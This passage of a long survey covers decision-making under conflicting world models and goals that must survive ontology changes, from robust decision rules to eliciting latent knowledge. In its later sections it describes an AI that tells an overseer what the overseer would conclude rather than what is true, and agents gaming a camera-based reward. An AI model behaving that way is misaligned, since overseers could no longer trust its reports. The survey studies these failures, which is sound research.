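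Suppose the records cover 990 ordinary days and 10 days of heavy storm. On each ordinary day, A gave what happened a probability 1.02 times as high as B did. On each storm day, B gave it a probability twice as high as A did. Each day multiplies the odds by that day's ratio, so if they start out even, the final odds in favour of A are

1.02⁹⁹⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 320,000 to 1.

The controller now gives B almost no weight. When the next heavy storm approaches, the controller holds the water, even though B was a much better model on all ten days of this kind.

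The arithmetic is correct, but Bayes's rule compared how well each model describes all the days, and the controller needed to know which one to use in a storm. If the controller keeps separate weights for storm days, the odds in a storm are 1,024 to 1 in favour of B, and it releases the water.

Separate weights have two drawbacks. Ten storms are not many, and dividing them further by season or wind direction would leave almost nothing to learn from. Somebody also has to think of each division and record the data for it. If B is better whenever the ground is frozen but nobody records frost, the controller's weights will never reflect that advantage.

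### Allowing for errors in every model

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) offers a rule for an agent that has several models and fears that none of them is correct. Bocconi University's *When Models Are Wrong* gives the example of a government that has to decide how to tax carbon dioxide emissions, using scenarios that different scientific communities built with different models.

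Let Q be the agent's set of models, let q be one of them, and let p be any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. The relative entropy R(p‖q) measures how far p is from q. It is zero if they are the same and rises as they move apart. An action with payoff u gets the score

V = min over p of { E_p[u] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) },

where E_p[u] is the expected payoff under p. The agent imagines an opponent who may change the probabilities to make the action look as bad as possible, but who pays a charge for moving away from the nearest model. The number λ sets the size of the charge. A small λ makes changes cheap, so it expresses a strong fear that the models are wrong.

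In practice nobody has to search through every possible p, because the score also equals

V = min over q in Q of −λ log E_q[e^(−u/λ)],

which uses only the agent's own models.

In the reservoir example, suppose that A's payoff of 2 for releasing all the water is an average over a 90 percent chance of 4 and a 10 percent chance of −16, because the town runs dry if the summer is hot, and that the other payoffs are certain. With λ at 100, releasing all scores 1.8, still above the 1 for releasing half. With λ at 10, the imagined opponent raises the chance of a dry town from 10 percent to about 45 percent, so releasing all scores −0.9 and the controller releases half instead. Emptying the reservoir, which had looked like the cautious choice, is cautious only if the controller trusts A's estimate of the chance of a hot summer.

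Several older rules are special cases of this formula. As λ grows without limit, the fear disappears and the score becomes the lowest expected payoff under any of the models, which is Wald's rule. If the agent has only one model, the formula becomes the multiplier criterion that the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed earlier. As λ shrinks towards zero, the score falls to the worst outcome possible under any of the models, which is −16 for releasing all.

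An agent using this rule may reject an action that all its models rate above the one it chooses. If every model assigned those same odds of 4 and −16 to "releasing all", every model would rate that action at 2, above a guaranteed payoff of 1. With λ at 10, the agent would still take the 1. This seems right if the models might share a mistake, which is also the worry about floating conclusions. But for simple bets, the agent still follows its models when they all agree on which event is more likely.

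A serious weakness of the rule is that it can't account for an outcome that all the models rule out, such as a dam failure, however small λ is. R(p‖q) is infinite if p allows something that q rules out, so the imagined opponent can never choose p. Watson and Holmes describe an older method that can cover such cases. The agent keeps its model for, say, 95 percent of the probability and assigns the other 5 percent to outcomes outside the model. If one of these is a dam failure with a payoff of −100, a certain payoff of 1 falls to 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05. But this method works only if someone has thought of dam failure and estimated its payoff.

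Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed λ, adding a model to the set never raises the value of the best action. This is odd, since a good new model ought to help. They acknowledge that a richer set of models might justify a larger λ, which could reverse the result.

The agent must still choose λ. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) makes the agent's concern about a missing model fade when one of its existing models explains past observations well. Depending on how quickly unexplained evidence raises this concern, the agent ends up maximising expected value, using the worst case or using Hansen and Sargent's rule. It may also cycle between behaviours. This is a sensible way to set λ in ordinary conditions, but a thousand quiet days would reduce the controller's concern just before a storm unlike any it has seen.

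### Hypotheses that leave most of the world open

An agent can also avoid false models by asserting less. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis doesn't have to give a probability for everything. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines a belief as a set of probability distributions that is closed and convex (so it includes every mixture of its members), and the expected value of an action as the lowest that any distribution in the set gives.

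For example, one hypothesis about the reservoir might be that at least 30 percent of the snow upstream will melt this week. This leaves the probability of rain unspecified, which no ordinary probability model can do. The hypothesis can be true even though the agent has no complete and correct model of the weather.

If several such hypotheses are true, each guarantees the controller some payoff. According to *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, an algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis will earn an average payoff about as good as the best of these guarantees, or better. For example, if the controller can guarantee 2 a week on one true hypothesis and 4 on another, the algorithm will average at least about 4 a week. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and reward.

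This is an attractive answer to misspecification, because someone who can't write down a true model of a river may still know some true things about it. However, it doesn't supply those truths. There is no guarantee if every hypothesis on the list is false, and only a weak one if the true hypotheses are too vague.

### Plans that cover many steps

A single table is enough for one storm, but a controller that plans a whole season needs a policy, which specifies an action for every situation it might reach.

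A computer can find the best policy for one model efficiently by working backwards from the last day, but this method fails when there are two models. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) proves that finding the policy with the best worst case across two models is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is always fast.

To prove this, suppose the controller must send surplus water down either the left channel or the right one every day.

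1. Under the first model, water in the left channel ruins a field and water in the right channel does no harm. Under the second model, it is the other way round.
2. The value of the field at risk changes from day to day. Over five days it is 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4.
3. The damage under the first model is the total for the days on which the controller chose left. The damage under the second is the total for the other days.
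4. The two totals always add up to 30, so the larger one is smallest when both are 15. The controller can achieve this by choosing left on the first two days and right on the rest.

Finding the best policy is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is a standard NP-hard problem. The number of possible policies grows from 32 for five days to about 10¹⁵ for fifty days.

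Tossing a coin every day would avoid the difficulty here, since the average damage would be 15 under each model. Li rules this out in a second construction, where randomising adds a penalty. Li also shows that a program which improves its policy by small steps can get stuck at one that every small change makes worse, even though a larger change would lead to a better policy. Finding the best policy is hard, even though it is easy to work out how a particular policy does under each model.

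Maximizing the average payoff across the models is hard too. Su and Petrik note that it is NP-hard when the policy may depend only on the date and the current state. The simplest shortcut is to average the models' probabilities and plan with the result, but this can badly misrepresent both models. Suppose the next ten days are all dry under A and all wet under B, and the models have equal weights. The chance of ten dry days is one half. The averaged model gives each day an independent 50 percent chance of being dry, so the chance of ten dry days falls to 1 in 1,024.

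Su and Petrik's own method keeps the models separate and adjusts their weights for each state the agent might reach. If A gives a 10 percent chance that the reservoir will be high by Wednesday and B gives 80 percent, then a high reservoir is evidence for B. If the weights start out equal, the weight on A should drop to about 0.11, and with the payoffs in the table the controller should release all. If the reservoir is not high, the weight on A rises to about 0.82, and the controller should release half. The method never does worse than the earlier method it builds on, but it can still miss the best policy.

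### Planning against a world that no model describes

Robust planning, which looks for the policy with the best worst case, becomes manageable if we assume that the imagined opponent can choose a model separately in each state, using A in one, B in another and any mixture of the two in a third. A computer can then work backwards through the states again. Grand-Clément shows that this assumption, known as rectangularity, is in a precise sense the weakest one that makes such methods work for every possible set of payoffs.

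The assumption changes the question, because parts of two models can combine into a world that neither model predicts. Consider two lakes in a chain. Model A gives a 20 percent chance that the upper lake overflows and, if it does, a 5 percent chance that the lower lake overflows too. Model B gives 2 percent and 50 percent. Under both models, the chance that both lakes overflow is 1 percent. But the opponent can take the 20 percent from A and the 50 percent from B, so the controller has to plan for a 10 percent chance.

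Whether this is a fault depends on why the models disagree. If each model is a complete account of how water moves, and one of them is right, the controller is guarding against something that cannot happen. Su and Petrik report that policies from this kind of planning are generally too conservative and do poorly when the models' errors are small. But if each model is wrong in different places, the combined world might be closer to the truth than either model.

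Free mixing can also remove any reason to learn. In an example of Grand-Clément's, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Under one model the first action always leads to a reward and the second never does, and under the other model the reverse is true. An agent that tosses a coin every time gets a reward on half its tries. It does better if it tosses a coin only on the first try, sees whether it gets a reward, and then always takes the action that works. Over ten tries, with no discount for delay, this raises the expected number of rewards from 5 to 9.5, whichever model is right.

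If the opponent can also mix the models, it can make both actions succeed half the time. The first try then reveals nothing, and no policy can guarantee an average above 5. A robust planner that allows this mixing assigns no value to an experiment that would nearly double its rewards if either original model were true. An engineer using such a planner would have to add the testing separately.

### Learning whom to follow over many rounds

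If the controller faces the same kind of decision many times, it can learn from results which model to follow without assuming that either is true. Computer scientists call this prediction with expert advice, where an "expert" is anything that makes a recommendation. The standard algorithm works like this:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, follow an expert chosen at random, with probability in proportion to its weight.
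3. Afterwards, work out what each expert's recommendation would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), and start the next round.

The number η sets the speed of learning. With N experts and T rounds, the controller's expected total loss exceeds that of the best single expert by at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The first part is the cost of finding out which expert is best, and the second is the cost of reacting too strongly to each result. The best choice of η makes the two parts equal, which gives a bound of

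√(T ln N / 2).

For two models and 1,000 rounds, this is √(1,000 × 0.693 / 2) ≈ 18.6. The best η is about 0.074, so a loss of 1 cuts a model's weight by about 7 percent. If the better model would have lost 200 in total, the controller's expected loss is at most about 219. This holds for any sequence of weather, even one that an enemy picked in advance.

Matching the better model overall isn't enough if each model is better in different conditions. In a variant of the algorithm, each expert makes recommendations only within its range. Each day, the controller chooses among the active experts and leaves the others' weights unchanged. It has a separate guarantee for each expert, covering only the days when that expert was active. This variant suits models with labelled ranges well.

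The guarantee is weak for rare conditions. Suppose A is active on all 1,000 days and B only on the 10 days of heavy storm. With η at 0.074, the controller may lose up to 9.4 more than B over those 10 days, and the maximum possible loss is 10. Setting η at 0.74 lowers this bound to 1.9 but raises the bound for A from 18.6 to 94.

The algorithm also needs too much computation for long plans. An engineer could treat every possible policy as an expert, but with ten states, three steps and two actions there are 2³⁰ policies, about a billion. The regret bound for 1,000 rounds rises only to about 102, but the controller has to track a billion weights. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (Brown, 2022) shows that no efficient method avoids this in general. Even with three-step plans, achieving low regret against the best policy is NP-hard if both the payoffs and the way the world responds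 to actions can change arbitrarily from round to round.

### Why these guarantees do not cover one irreversible error

The bound of 18.6 applies only if no single loss is greater than 1. Suppose an ordinary bad day is a loss of 1 and a dam failure is a loss of 1,000. To use the algorithm, the engineer has to divide every loss by 1,000, so a dam failure becomes 1 and a bad day becomes 0.001. The bound is still 18.6, but that is now equivalent to more than eighteen dam failures.

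The algorithm also learns from a mistake only after making it. It starts with equal weights, so on the first day there is a 50 percent chance that the controller follows A and holds the water. If B is right, holding the water causes a flood. Reducing A's weight would help on later days, but the flood may already have destroyed the town. Low regret also does not mean that the controller did well. Regret compares the controller with its own models on the days that occurred, so if both models recommended holding, its regret is zero even if there was a flood.

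An engineer can partly solve this by removing dangerous actions before learning starts. For instance, the engineer could block the controller from holding the water whenever either model predicts that the dam will overflow. The controller would then choose only between releasing half and releasing all, where a wrong choice loses at most 5 points, so it could safely learn from experience which is better. This applies the worst-case rule only to irreversible damage and avoids most of the pessimism that Watson and Holmes complain about.

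A measurement is also worth far more than the 3 points in the example when the action that follows is irreversible. This holds only if the measurement itself puts nothing at risk, like the one upstream. Holding the water for a day to see whether it overflows would show which model is right, but it would risk an overflow.

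## Keeping a goal fixed when the world model changes

The reservoir controller could score every action under both of its models because everyone agreed on how good each outcome was. That agreement is harder to reach when the models contain different things, because a goal that makes sense in one model may mean something else in the other or have no meaning there.

Suppose an engineer tells the valve agent to keep a pipe full, with no empty space inside. In the continuous model, the agent can do this by pumping in enough liquid. In the particle model, there is always empty space between the molecules, so no amount of pumping will fill the pipe. An instruction to slow down the molecules near the filter makes sense only in the particle model, because the continuous model has no molecules. An agent that may choose which model to use when judging its goal could report success whenever the goal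 is achieved in either one.

A single agent can face the same difficulty when it replaces one model with another. *Ontological Breakthroughs and Individuation of Phenomena in the Natural and Human Sciences* (McAllister, 2026) describes replacing a theory with one that has a radically different ontology as a characteristic form of scientific progress. An agent told to keep an electron in Bohr's smallest orbit would have lost its target when it adopted quantum mechanics, which has no such orbits.

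Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that keeping a goal fixed when the world model changes involves several different problems. The new model may describe the same things in more or less detail, as when physicists found that atoms have parts. The context may change instead. A pointing finger, for example, is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. Or the goal may concern something that doesn't exist, such as finding the sister of someone who has none. Most of the theory deals with changes in the level of detail.

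### De Blanc's map from new states to old ones

An agent is in an ontological crisis if it has a new world model but its goal is still defined in terms of the old one. The name comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). In one of the paper's examples, a programmer tells an agent to hold a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

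De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of states. For each action x, a table of probabilities Tˣ gives the chance of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the chance of each observation in each state. The goal is a utility function U, which gives every state of the old model a score. The method translates it in three steps:

1. Construct a map φ that assigns each new state to an old state, or to several old states with probabilities.
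2. Score each new state by the average score of the old states that φ assigns to it. This gives the new goal, U∘φ.
3. Choose φ, along with a second map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, so that each model can stand in for the other when predicting.

To predict with the old model, the agent translates its new state into old terms, works out the action's effect there, and translates the result back. The combination φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should therefore be close to T₁ˣ, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The observations should match too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same should hold when translating from the old model to the new one. De Blanc measures closeness by relative entropy, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues do in their decision rule.

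In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from ten random maps, improved each by small changes, and kept the best result:

| New cell | Old cell | Score under the new goal |
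|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent walks to the corridor's actual right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc acknowledges that someone might conceivably want it to stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

The translation is still inaccurate for the middle cells. An agent that steps right from cell 3 always arrives in cell 4, but predicting this step through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 36 percent and cell 5 about 50 percent. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

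### Two good maps that favour opposite plans

The roughness didn't matter in the corridor because the goal concerned only the right end. Suppose instead that the goal gives 10 points for standing in old cell 3, which has a charger, and 6 for standing at the left end, which has a weaker one. New cell 4 is blocked, so the agent has to choose between the left end and the middle cell. If φ sends the middle cell to old cell 3, the middle is worth 10 points and the agent should go there. If φ sends it to old cell 2, the middle is worth nothing and the agent should go left.

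De Blanc's measure doesn't distinguish between these two maps, because they are mirror images and match the predictions equally well. The fifty-fifty map matches the predictions better than either. Under that map, the middle cell is worth about 5, so the agent goes left, even though the cell either has a charger or doesn't.

More data may not settle which map is right. Suppose the reservoir controller aims to keep the water level as high as possible, and its old model treats the reservoir as one body of water. The controller then learns that the reservoir has two basins of equal size, joined by a gate that has always been open. The old "level" could correspond to the average of the two basins' levels or to the lower one. The two levels have always been equal, so both maps fit every past measurement. Now the controller considers closing the gate, which would let the reservoir catch more water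 in total.

| Plan | Levels in the two basins | Average | Lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the gate | 14 m and 6 m | 10 m | 6 m |
| Leave it open | 9 m and 9 m | 9 m | 9 m |

Closing the gate is better under the first map, and leaving it open is better under the second. If the town draws on both basins together, the average is the right measure. If each basin supplies a different village, the lower level may matter more. The old goal doesn't include the reason for wanting a high level, because nobody needed to give a reason when there was only one level.

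The controller could ask its programmers. *Ontology identification*, an article that Pärnpuu attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, warns that this may not always work, because "programmer" is also a term in the agent's ontology. An agent that had defined programmers as things made of atoms might not know how to find them after it stopped believing in atoms. This seems unlikely to be a problem for a reservoir controller that has a phone number to call.

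The article points out that people would have to make choices the original goal left open. If an agent wants carbon and then learns about neutrons, somebody has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The facts about carbon-14 don't determine the answer, just as facts about chimpanzees' brains don't by themselves determine how much people should care about chimpanzees.

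### An agent that never leaves its first ontology

De Blanc assumes that the agent replaces its ontology. One objection is that an agent would never do this if its goal and its prior (the probabilities it starts with) used the same ontology. Such an agent considers only hypotheses stated in its original terms, and new evidence only shifts probability among them. Its goal therefore always applies and never needs translating.

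*Ontology identification* gives an example of how badly this could turn out. An agent with unlimited computing power has to turn as much matter as possible into diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers know only the physics of 1900, so the agent can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms. Then it sees the results of quantum experiments. Its simplest hypothesis is that an enormous computer, built of indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer, and nobody knows what it would do to our universe as a result.

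So the goal does stay the same, as the objection says, but only as a formula. The objection assumes that the first ontology can reproduce any observation, however awkwardly, and that the agent will keep using it anyway. It also assumes that somebody wrote the goal and the prior in the same terms, whereas a large neural network learns its own representation of the world during training.

Some agents are also built to look for mistakes in their ontology. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes one that prioritizes these mistakes as it explores unfamiliar games. It uses a language model to write a program that predicts the game, and keeps notes in English because ordinary language may be better for recording unsettled hypotheses. An agent like this may quickly notice that its ontology is wrong, but it still needs a way to decide what an old goal should mean in a new ontology.

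A different problem arises if the agent can consider every possible computer program as a hypothesis. The best program may model the world in detail, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. The programmers could instead reward the agent for seeing diamonds, since its observations keep the same form whatever its model, but the agent could then earn the reward by holding pictures of diamonds in front of its camera. De Blanc rejects such goals because people care about the world, not the agent's inputs.

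*Ontology identification* suggests allowing only hypotheses that represent causes, so that a goal could refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. It also predicts that the problem will arise long before an AI discovers new physics. A goal defined in the old representation stops referring to anything as soon as the agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### Concepts that carry over to another model

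A programmer could avoid some of this by stating the goal in terms that any good replacement model would also contain. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about which latent variables have this property. Latent variables are quantities that nobody observes directly but that explain what people observe. For example, the bias of a loaded die explains why it keeps landing on six.

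Suppose Alice and Bob both observe 1,000 rolls of a die. Call the first 500 rolls X₁ and the other 500 X₂. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible set of results, but they may explain the results with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once she knows the latent variable. If she knows the bias, the first 500 rolls tell her nothing more about the next 500.
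- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ is enough to work out the latent variable. Here 500 rolls give the chance of a six to within about 2 percentage points, so each half gives nearly the same answer.

The theorem states that if Alice's latent variable is natural, and Bob's latent variables also satisfy mediation, then the values of Bob's variables determine the value of Alice's.

When both conditions hold exactly, Bob's variables determine Alice's. Suppose instead that for some value of Bob's variables, Alice's could be either a or b. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's value, so X₁ would sometimes indicate a while X₂ indicated b. This contradicts redundancy, which requires them always to indicate the same value.

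Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other latent variable has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since knowing X₁ trivially makes X₁ and X₂ independent. If Alice's variable must be a function of any variable Bob might choose, X₁ alone has to determine it. The same argument applies to X₂, and together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

Real data seldom meet the conditions exactly, but the theorem still holds approximately when the errors are small. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians are likely to differ only if the coin is almost fair, so on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits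 of uncertainty about the first median. The total error is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Anyone who knows the coin's bias can therefore predict the median with little uncertainty.

Temperature is approximately a natural latent for a gas in equilibrium. Any small region of the gas is enough to estimate it, and the details of distant regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. This suggests that the programmer in de Blanc's first example could have stated the goal in terms of temperature instead of moving atoms. A quantum model that predicted the same measurements in each region, and explained why those measurements are related, would then also have to determine the temperature. The agent would still have to work out how to calculate it from the quantum model, because the theorem proves only that a way exists.

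### What happens where the predictions differ

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree completely about the probabilities of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about other observations, but the guarantee doesn't cover those. The valve agent's models may predict the same pressures in gentle flow, even though they disagree about what a liquid is. If pressure meets the two conditions there, a goal about pressure can carry over from one model to the other. In violent flow the models may predict different pressures, and then the theorem guarantees nothing. Natural latents therefore can't determine what a goal means when contradictory models give different forecasts.

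An agent's own actions can also destroy the conditions. While the gate between the two basins is open, the water level is a natural latent because a gauge in either basin is enough to measure it, so the goal of a high level seemed clear. Once the gate closes, neither gauge gives the level in the other basin, and the controller has to choose whether its goal refers to the average or the lower level. Before carrying out a plan, an agent could check whether the measurements that define its goal would still agree afterwards, and treat disagreement as a warning.

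Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents don't always exist, and part of the theory is unfinished. In a looser version, each part of the data gives the same information about the latent variable without determining its value. In an online post, also called *Natural Latents*, they announced a proof that whenever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. They later added that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the question was still open.

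Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers models with many latent variables. *Elementary condensation* summarises the theory as claiming, roughly, that data have a right set of concepts and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on them. If points are scattered in four clusters that form two pairs, for example, a good model has one variable for each cluster's position and another for each pair's. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains that in the ideal case, where a single point determines every variable that affects it, two such models correspond concept by concept, provided that each concept includes the broader variables above it. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this result. Condensation also starts from a single set of probabilities for the data, so it doesn't resolve the difficulty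 with conflicting forecasts.

In practice, concepts are less stable than these theorems might suggest. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that concepts split, merge and change names as people revise their explanations to predict more. A programmer who wants a goal to last should therefore prefer a quantity that people can already measure in several independent ways.

### Questions in the overseer's terms

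An overseer's world model may also contradict the agent's. Suppose the overseer thinks of liquid as continuous and asks the valve agent, which uses the particle model, whether the pipe is full. The agent could answer "no" because there are gaps between the molecules, which would be accurate but useless. A helpful agent would work out that the overseer wants to know about air pockets and report whether there are any.

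The agent could also give answers that the overseer likes by predicting what the overseer would conclude from the pressure gauge and saying that. As long as the gauge works, these answers match the ones the agent would give by reporting its own knowledge. If the gauge sticks while the pipe is empty, an agent that reports its own knowledge warns the overseer, while an agent that predicts the overseer's conclusion says the pipe is full.

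In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". They called an AI that does this a direct translator, and one that instead predicts a person's conclusions a human simulator. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), later research found that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that simple measurements of a network's internal activity recover some information about what is true. Models therefore often have useful knowledge before they express it reliably.

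*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what training can achieve. It counts an answer as honest if the agent's own model makes that answer most probable. In one example, an engineer trains an AI to judge whether code is correct. Every label in training is right, but some code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find. An AI that reports whether the code is correct and one that predicts the engineer's labels get identical scores in training. If nothing else in the training method favors one capable agent over another, it may produce the one that predicts labels.

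Mistakes in the feedback make the result worse. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn, every agent that is fully capable by the training's own standard will simulate the evaluator, because the agent earns more reward by repeating those mistakes than by correcting them.

The theorem for perfect feedback shows that the simulator is possible but doesn't show that it is likely. A developer could also examine an agent's internal activity, as well as its answers, for a reason to prefer the honest agent. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, tells it how good each one is, and then asks for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. This may work well if the model has learned what makes an evaluator better. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the developer still depends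 on the model to generalize correctly beyond the evaluators it was trained with.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, and they explicitly set aside mismatched ontologies. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. The overseer's question about the full pipe is a mild case of this problem, because a person can easily explain what the question meant. An overseer who lacks the concepts behind the agent's plan may not know which question to ask.

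### Recovering a world model from what an agent does

An overseer might infer the agent's beliefs from its choices instead of asking about them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible for an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The overseer needs only the agent's policy for each goal.

The method uses goals that offer a choice between two incompatible results. Suppose an overseer wants to know how often a pump starts when the agent presses its switch.

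1. Offer the agent two ways to succeed over 100 presses. It can commit to the pump starting at most 20 times, or to its starting more than 20 times, and it shows which by its first action.
2. A capable agent picks whichever is more likely.
3. Repeat with 21, 22 and so on. If the agent's choice switches at 30, the chance that the pump starts is about 30 percent.

Let P be the true probability of some change after an action, n the largest number of steps in a goal, and δ the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is at most

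√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07. Goals with a hundred times as many steps reduce it to about 0.007. The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always acts perfectly.

They also tested the method on an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

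This result means that if an agent can achieve all the goals the method uses, its choices determine a single set of probabilities, even if it used several inconsistent models to make them. The overseer can then check a plan against that set. But the theorem recovers how the world works, not what the agent believes. To recover its beliefs, Richens and colleagues have to assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to a single model of its own. An agent that judges some goals by one model and others by a contradictory model might not satisfy that assumption.

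The method also requires that the agent observe everything relevant and that the overseer already have a list of the possible states. It therefore can't reveal a latent variable missing from that list. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if it could see only part of the world.

The probability of a rare event is hard to recover accurately even when the list is complete. If a dam has a true probability of 0.1 percent of failing after a particular action, and n is still 101 and δ is still 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.47 percentage points. The recovered probability could therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly six times the true one.

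## Experiments on AI systems given conflicting or unreliable predictions

The obvious experiment is to give an AI agent two world models that each predict well but contradict each other, and record which one it uses for each decision, but none of the studies below does this. Researchers have mostly tested agents with one source of predictions, or with two sources when the researchers already knew which was better. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves its highest level of capability for a system that revises its own model when predictions fail. An agent with two good models would first have to work out which one to revise.

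### Asking one model to verify and then to refute

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a version of Belnap's computer whose informant is a language model. Their program asks the language model, in separate requests, whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. Together the answers give one of Belnap's four values, which the program stores so that it can't change halfway through a proof.

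They tested the method on two sets of 400 question-and-answer pairs, half of them with a wrong answer. One set came from GPQA, which has difficult science questions, and the other from SimpleQA, which has short factual ones. The informants were three large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and a smaller relative of each. As a baseline, the same models simply judged each answer true or false. The score, macro-F1, averages how well a model identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, and a perfect score is 1. These are the results for the large models:

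| | One true-or-false request | Separate requests to verify and refute |
|---|---|---|
| Score on GPQA | 0.633 | 0.699 |
| Score on SimpleQA | 0.657 | 0.736 |
| Share of GPQA answers judged | 100% | 59% |
| Time per GPQA answer | 12 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Text processed per GPQA answer | 2,213 tokens | 4,782 tokens |

The higher scores cover only the answers on which the program reached a verdict. On GPQA, the program abstained on the 30 percent of answers that the language model both verified and refuted, and on the 11 percent that it neither verified nor refuted.

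Because half the answers were wrong, we can read the scores roughly as shares of correct verdicts. Out of 100 GPQA answers, the baseline then judges 63 correctly and 37 incorrectly. The new method judges 41 correctly and 18 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 41. If the two methods agree wherever both give a verdict, the baseline was right on only 22 of the 41 answers on which the new method abstains, little better than chance. Abstaining on these makes sense if a person can look into them later, but an agent controlling a valve has to leave it in some position even when it abstains.

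The value "both" may also reflect a model's tendencies as much as the evidence. In one test on SimpleQA, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59 percent of the statements and almost always did at least one. The Claude models did both for 20 percent and neither for 30 percent.

Allen and colleagues prove that their reasoner keeps its logical guarantees when a language model supplies the values, though those values may be false. They tested it on 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines. Some of the rules were deliberately wrong, such as one stating that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The program derived 712 more statements, checked them with GPT-4o and found 92 contradictions. In 25 of these, a rule implied that an opioid was not addictive and GPT-4o refuted it. The contradictions did not make every other statement derivable, and the whole run took about 13 minutes. However, the researchers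 knew which side of the contradictions to believe because they had planted the errors.

### Stored knowledge against supplied documents

A document given to a language model can also contradict what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from conflicts between documents and from conflicts within the model's stored knowledge, which appear when the model answers a rephrased question differently. A stored fact is much less than a world model, but an agent built on a language model often receives its forecasts as text, so it matters what makes the model accept a text as true.

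*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments whose results seem to conflict. When researchers swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept their stored answer 47 percent of the time. When researchers supplied a fluent passage written to support a different answer, models followed the passage 96 percent of the time. With 50 to 100 passages, models gave their stored answer less than 3.6 percent of the time. However, fluency is not evidence that a passage is true, and repetition is evidence only if the passages come from independent sources.

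Newer models are vulnerable too. The same paper reports an experiment in which Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on questions that required stored knowledge. The model answered 89.2 percent correctly, but only 33.7 percent when it also received highly plausible material that contradicted that knowledge.

Other experiments looked at when models resist information that contradicts their stored knowledge. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that models hold to stored knowledge more firmly when they are more confident of it, as with capital cities compared with Olympic winners, and that larger models hold to it more. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), documents are least persuasive about facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is unfortunate because a recent document is most useful for a fact that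 may have changed since training.

### Agents offered an accurate simulator

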